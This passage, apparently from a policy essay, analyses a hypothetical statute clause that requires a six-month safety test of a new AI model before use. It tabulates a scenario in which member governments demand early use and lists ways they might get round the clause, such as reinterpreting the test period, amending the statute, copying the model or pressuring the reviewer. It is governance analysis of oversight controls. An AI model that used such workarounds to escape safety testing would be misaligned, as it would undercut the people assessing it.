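The half-test minimum in paragraph 3 is a compromise that allows some early use in a real emergency, which may make the members less likely to abandon the whole clause. A stricter founder could remove paragraphs 1 to 4 and forbid early use, but the members would then have to break the rule openly to move any faster.

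### The six-month test under the clause

In the ten-signatures case, the rival makes its announcement on day 21 of the test, and the letter arrives on day 31. The table compares what the members ask for with what the clause would allow.

| Day of the test | Under the members' request | Under the clause |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | The letter arrives | The assessor begins work |
| 42 | Researchers start using the model | Testers are still measuring what it can do |
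| 61 | Use continues | The assessor reports and testers begin watching the model work |
| 91 | Use continues | The earliest day for limited use |
| 122 and 152 | Use continues | Renewal needs seven votes, then eight |
| 183 | Use continues | The full test ends |

The assessor most likely cannot confirm the announcement, because nobody outside the rival programme can check it. The safety authority must then refuse, and the test runs to day 183. The authority would not have to choose between its own judgement and a demand signed by ten powerful governments, and its experts could point to a rule that those governments had accepted before they became afraid.

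If the assessor confirms the advance and the reviewer agrees, researchers could start limited work on day 91. Suppose the model has a fault that appears only after testers have watched it for ten weeks. The testers would find it on day 131, after 40 days of limited use, and the safety authority could stop the work at once. If the lab had completed the full test first, testers would have found the fault before anyone used the model. Under the members' request, researchers would have been using the model since day 42, with nobody assigned to look for the fault.

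The members could try to get round the clause by declaring that the six months included earlier tests of another model, but the reviewer could reject that reading and withhold its part of the key. They might amend the statute, but the change would not cover this model and would need another state's consent. They might also let each country decide for itself, as EU governments could with vaccines. The key would make that harder, but the statute should also forbid it.

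The key would not stop a determined member from training a similar model in its own country. The lab's engineers know how they built the first one, and some of them work for governments that signed the letter. Copying it would still take money, computers and time, perhaps more than the test had left. The members could also pressure the reviewer's country by offering it early access to the model or threatening its trade.

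Even if it worked as intended, the clause could also do harm. If the rival's claim was true but the assessor failed to confirm it, the lab would lose the 141 days that the letter was meant to save. American intelligence underestimated the Soviet programme before its first atomic test, so the founders would have to accept this risk when they signed.
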